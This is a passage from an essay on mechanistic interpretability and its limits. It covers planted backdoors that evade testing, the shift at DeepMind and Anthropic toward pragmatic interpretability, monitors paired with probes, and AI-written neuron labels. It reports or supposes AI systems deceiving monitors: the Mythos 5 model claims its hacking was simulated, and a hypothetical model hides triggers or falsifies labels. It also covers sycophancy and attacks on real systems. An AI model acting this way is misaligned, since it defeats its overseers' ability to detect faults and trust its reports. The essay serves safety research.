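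In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that this happens in trained networks too. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and tried two strategies. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The other starts from a possible algorithm and looks for activations that match it. Neither strategy gave a unique explanation. In one network trained on exclusive-or, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly, and on average each could be read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways. Under the second strategy, several algorithms also matched the same network.

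One reply is that explanations needn't be unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same animal through organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. Explanations of networks should likewise be useful for understanding causes, predicting behaviour and intervening.

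This answers only part of the objection, because accounts of an animal's organs and cells are compatible, whereas two algorithms proposed for the same step may contradict each other. For verification, a contradiction doesn't matter if both explanations predict the same behaviour on every input that matters. It is a problem if they agree on all the tested inputs but disagree on others, since Sharkey and colleagues count predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs as a mark of understanding.

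When two explanations survive, researchers can look for an input on which the explanations differ and run the network on it, which will eliminate at least one of them. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) eliminates the second pair as a full explanation. This method works only for explanations that somebody has thought of, and nobody can list the rest for a large network. A proof avoids this problem because a correct bound on a network's behaviour holds even if the explanation used to find it was one of many.

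### Faults that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a fault that no feasible test will reveal, and that for some simple kinds of network even full access to the weights doesn't help detect it.

Ordinary training probably won't produce a fault of exactly this kind, because the planted fault depends on a secret that somebody chose in order to hide it. Gradient descent involves no such secret and strengthens only what reduces the error on the training examples, so it doesn't favour a well-hidden response to a trigger that never appears in them.

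A capable model could still have a fault that testers can't trigger. It might misbehave only when it sees something they can't fake, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. A general ability to recognise good evidence that it is no longer in a test would be enough for this. Black-box testing would fail much as it does for the planted fault. But nobody would have deliberately scrambled the model's internals, so the theorem gives no reason to think that looking inside would also fail.

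The result applies more directly when someone wants to hide a fault. That could be a dishonest developer, an intruder, or an AI system that helps train its successor. An inspector who receives only the finished weights may be unable to certify them, however good interpretability becomes. Controlling the training, including the random numbers it uses, would be a better defence. It may also be possible to disable a fault without finding it. For instance, rewording every input before it reaches the model could be enough if the trigger has to match a secret pattern exactly.

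### What the theorems leave open

Developers choose what to build, so they don't have to verify arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues propose starting from components that provably have a property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In their simplest example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the estimate to be between 0 and 1. The output is then always a valid probability, whatever the network does, but it may still be wrong about the cat. For more complex properties, they would run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects. The difficulty is then in writing the judge, which for harmful advice is the same unsolved specification problem as before.

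Developers can also train networks to be easier to check. Training can favour weights that keep most ReLUs either always on or always off over the allowed inputs, which reduces the number of cases in a proof. But a neuron of this kind computes only a linear function on those inputs, and a network made only of linear functions can't compute exclusive-or. None of the theorems shows how much ability a large model would lose, so that has to be measured by experiment.

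Finally, the theorems concern certainty, and much weaker assurance may be enough. Sampling still works with 10^5000 possible inputs, because the 3/n rule doesn't depend on their number. But an attacker who knows a trigger won't choose inputs at random, so the rule doesn't cover attacks.

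## Should researchers aim for full understanding or for partial knowledge that works

Researchers can't expect certainty about a large model, so they have to decide how much understanding to aim for. Some want to know what every part of a network does, while others want only enough knowledge to solve a particular problem, even if most of the network stays unexplained. Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has moved from the first group to the second.

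### Nanda's doubts about reliability

In a personal reply to Amodei's essay in 2025, Nanda rejected an argument for interpretability that he had once accepted. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would have much more trouble faking the computation behind its words, so highly reliable safeguards require looking inside the model. Nanda objects that people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a strict standard but assume that interpretability would meet it. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current research, whether it studies models' internals or their behaviour, will achieve that for systems far more intelligent than people.

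Nanda's first reason is that the tools miss some of a model's features and lead people to misread others. His second is that nobody knows what a large model is really computing, so researchers can't check explanations directly and rely on substitutes, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. His third is that any clean structure in a model is surrounded by a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned patterns. He guesses that deception would belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

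Nanda also thinks it is extremely hard to prove a negative. A researcher who finds a circuit for deception has learned something important, but one who finds nothing may have missed it, and Nanda doesn't know whether explaining 90% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule deception out. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models, and scaling them up would probably take a lot of work by other language models, which also make mistakes. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

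If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, researchers should miss less than Nanda feared. That would help much less with proving that a system has no fault, because a fault could still lie in the small part they haven't explained. Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast, since it is about what future research can achieve.

He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of protection. A probe that needs little compute could run on everything a model does and trigger a slower monitor when its score is high. Steering could make a model behave as if nobody were testing it, and people could use a readout to come up with explanations for strange behaviour, then check them by other means. A layer like this can be useful even if it is less accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

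Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of harmful sessions and a probe misses 50%. The probe is worse on its own, but using both would cut the misses to 10% if the two miss sessions independently. If the probe misses every session that the monitor misses, it adds only false alarms. Anthropic's review of the Mythos 5 incident gives some reason to hope that the two make different mistakes. The monitor that read the transcript accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, while the probes flagged much of the hacking anyway.

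### Google DeepMind turns to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses whatever method solves them. It accepts that much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

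The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Nanda's examples include working out a hidden goal that somebody has planted in a model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the larger goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

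The team adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had judged them by how little error they left for a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what a lower error would make possible. The team learned far more from testing SAE probes on harmful prompts, which largely refuted its prediction that readable features would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

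Advances in AI also contributed to the change. Models are now capable enough that researchers can study questions about their behaviour that used to be theoretical. But most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models acting as agents in complicated environments and writing long chains of thought.

The team models its new approach on Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that simple steering had worked better in that audit than more complex methods. The audit is a good example of partial knowledge changing an assessment, but the team overstates what it showed by saying that Sonnet 4.5 chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its steering had weakened the model's good behaviour along with its awareness of being tested.

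The team wants more researchers to take the pragmatic approach, but doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from scientific breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone picked only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since few people remember the curious researchers whose work led nowhere. The team accepts curiosity-driven work if researchers set a time limit and then test their findings on a proxy task.

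A different critic calls the pragmatic approach a trap. Research that uses a model's internals takes more time and money than black-box methods, yet has to compete with them. If only the winners continue, the field will keep whatever improves a score and stop asking separately whether it has learned how the model works. This critic thinks natural language autoencoders already fail in two ways, because nobody can trace their descriptions to parts of an activation and some details may be invented.

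A team that funded only the tools that did best in AuditBench would have dropped all the white-box ones. That would be a mistake if white-box tools find different faults from black-box tools, as in the example of the monitor and the probe. A fairer proxy task would measure how much a white-box method adds to the best black-box methods, rather than whether it beats them.

### How much must an explanation cover?

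The two sides also disagree about a number. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier written debate in which Nanda took part, discusses how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for. One way to measure this is to remove a part of the model and see how far the loss rises, then put in a program that does what the explanation says and see how far the loss falls again:

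share explained = (loss without the part − loss with the explanation) / (loss without the part − loss of the intact model)

Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 6 with the part removed and 2.1 with the explanation in its place. The share explained is 3.9/4, or 97.5%, but a noticeably weaker model might also have a loss of 2.1. A sceptic in the debate, who wanted about 99%, estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave something no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could omit everything that made GPT-4 more capable, including anything that made it more dangerous.

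Explanations at the time fell far short of that. The participants thought the usual account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has seen before, would explain 10 to 20% of what those heads contribute. One head in GPT-2 small discourages the model from repeating a word. Researchers could explain 77% of what it contributes, or 30 to 40% with a more specific account.

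The more hopeful side replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, and that researchers might understand those things without explaining the rest. They added that some of the missing percentage could come from the test, because replacing one part of a model disturbs the others. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to explain a known behaviour. But the hopeful side also thought the standard would be something like 99.9% for ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature a model has.

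### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, thinks people have been too quick to write off ambitious interpretability. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he compares pragmatic work to fixing a program by printing messages at various points as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they can suggest a false explanation. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state as it runs, often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Understanding should help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming or only confused.

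He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail than developers who know only that it seems to work.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work with causal scrubbing and other strict tests, although every current method scores zero on the strictest of them. Researchers have little incentive to write a paper that passes a stricter test with a circuit no more exciting than the last one, because it may seem unimpressive. Gao thinks the field should value rigour more. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Researchers might then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

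The circuit for counting brackets supports him to some extent, because it let researchers predict a failure that ordinary models shared. Some evidence also suggests that knowledge carries over from one network to another, since two different kinds of network learned to add using the same trigonometry. But nobody has yet used a circuit to tell whether a frontier model was scheming or confused. Anthropic faced much the same question after the Mythos 5 incident, and its readouts were inconclusive.

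One reader asked Gao what full understanding would mean. No person can hold a whole model in their head, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail. Even if a person only had to answer one question at a time, with as long as they needed for each, they could be sure of an answer only by showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes it wrong.

Adding a third neuron to the exclusive-or network would show how an explanation can work on some inputs and fail on others. Let h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 10), and let the output be h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3. The old explanation still holds when the inputs add up to 10 or less. For (8, 8) it predicts 16 − 30 = −14, but h3 is 6 and adds 30, so the output is 16. The extra neuron is easy to spot among three, but in a model with 1.6 million neurons, someone would have to rule out such surprises everywhere.

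Gao could settle for answers that are much more robust than those from pragmatic methods. The same reader used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks that self-repair, and attention heads that work against the right answer, make it hard in practice. It is also unclear how the ambitious approach would then differ from the pragmatic one. The reader likes most of the projects Gao recommends and wants them to continue, so the two disagree more about what to expect from the projects than about whether to fund them.

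### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise from their training.

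Lindsey argues that safety work already needs interpretability. When developers investigate incidents such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems, they want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced it. They also need to explain the causes to the public and predict how further training will affect a model's alignment.

He also worries that black-box monitoring may get worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This affects the argument about baselines because, if written reasoning becomes less informative, a white-box method that performs worse than a black-box one today could perform better in two years without improving, and a team that had dropped it would have to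 start again.

The new priorities are compatible with Amodei's goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, because detection may not require a complete account of the network. But success in explaining known incidents is weak evidence of how many problems interpretability would detect.

The change at Anthropic also doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. A team can postpone a long project for urgent work, and Lindsey describes plenty of urgent work. But the change does mean that fewer people at one of the leading laboratories are testing whether full understanding is achievable.

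### Does complexity defeat the project?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, never believed in the ambitious goal. He and Laura Hiscott have argued that mechanistic interpretability is misguided because complex systems can't readily be understood by reducing them to parts. In a comment on the DeepMind post, he notes that he deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a survey of research directions. He considers DeepMind's disappointment entirely foreseeable, and blames the field's long attachment to one approach on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. Such a culture may help explain why researchers were slow to change course, but it isn't evidence about whether networks can be understood.

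A more serious argument is that these models are too complex for a person to understand fully. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly as much as the text of 140,000 long books. An explanation short enough for a person to read has to leave out nearly all of that. Sometimes this does no harm. The trigonometry in the network that adds numbers fits on a page and replaces most of its neurons, because the weights repeat one simple method many times. Researchers still don't know how much of a language model is repetitive in this way and how much consists of separate facts and behaviours.

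Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers a stronger version of the objection, in which faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless to people. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. Unlike biologists, interpretability researchers can record every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. But people built only the training procedure, which then produced the mechanisms inside the network. Biology is also a better precedent for partial knowledge than for complete understanding, because medicine has achieved a great deal without a full account of even one cell.

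Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved anything. In 2013 two researchers built the best image classifier of its time using a new method of attributing a network's outputs, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for another family of language models.

Potts is much less satisfied with interpretability's record on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, OpenAI didn't analyse any circuits to do this. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. He wrote this in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic published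 its audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which steering revealed that such tests had started to fail.

### Could AI do the work?

Almost everyone in this dispute allows that AI systems may do most of the research. Cammarata wants people to study neurons and circuits directly and to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Nanda says he can't reason well about what thousands of years of research by AI systems would produce, and he explicitly makes this an exception to his pessimism. Such systems could, for example, inspect every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail, but he suspects they would be more useful supervising other AI systems.

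Most of the evidence so far comes from small, well-defined tasks, such as describing neurons, labelling attribution graphs and re-examining circuits that experts had already explained. None of it shows that an agent can explain a large model that nobody has explained before. To measure progress, researchers will need to test agents on unpublished circuits, so that they can't answer from memory.

Checking the labels may be harder than producing them. A person who spent one minute on the label of each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million neuron poles would need 55,000 hours, or about 27 working years, so people could check only a sample. If they checked 3,000 labels at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the error rate was below 0.1%. Up to 3,300 labels could still be wrong. That may not matter if the mistakes are accidental and scattered, but an AI system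 could hide something by falsifying only a few labels.

A second AI system could check every label, though it might miss the same errors as the first, particularly if both came from the same company or learned from the same papers. Auditors could test the checker by adding labels they know are false and counting how many it catches. As with planted faults in a model, the result would hold only for false labels of a similar kind.

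Gao's strict tests would be more valuable in this situation because they don't depend on who wrote the explanation. However, a label that is wrong only on rare inputs would still pass if the tests used ordinary text, and an AI system that was hiding something would have an incentive to write labels that are wrong on those inputs. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every input, which nobody has yet produced for a language model.
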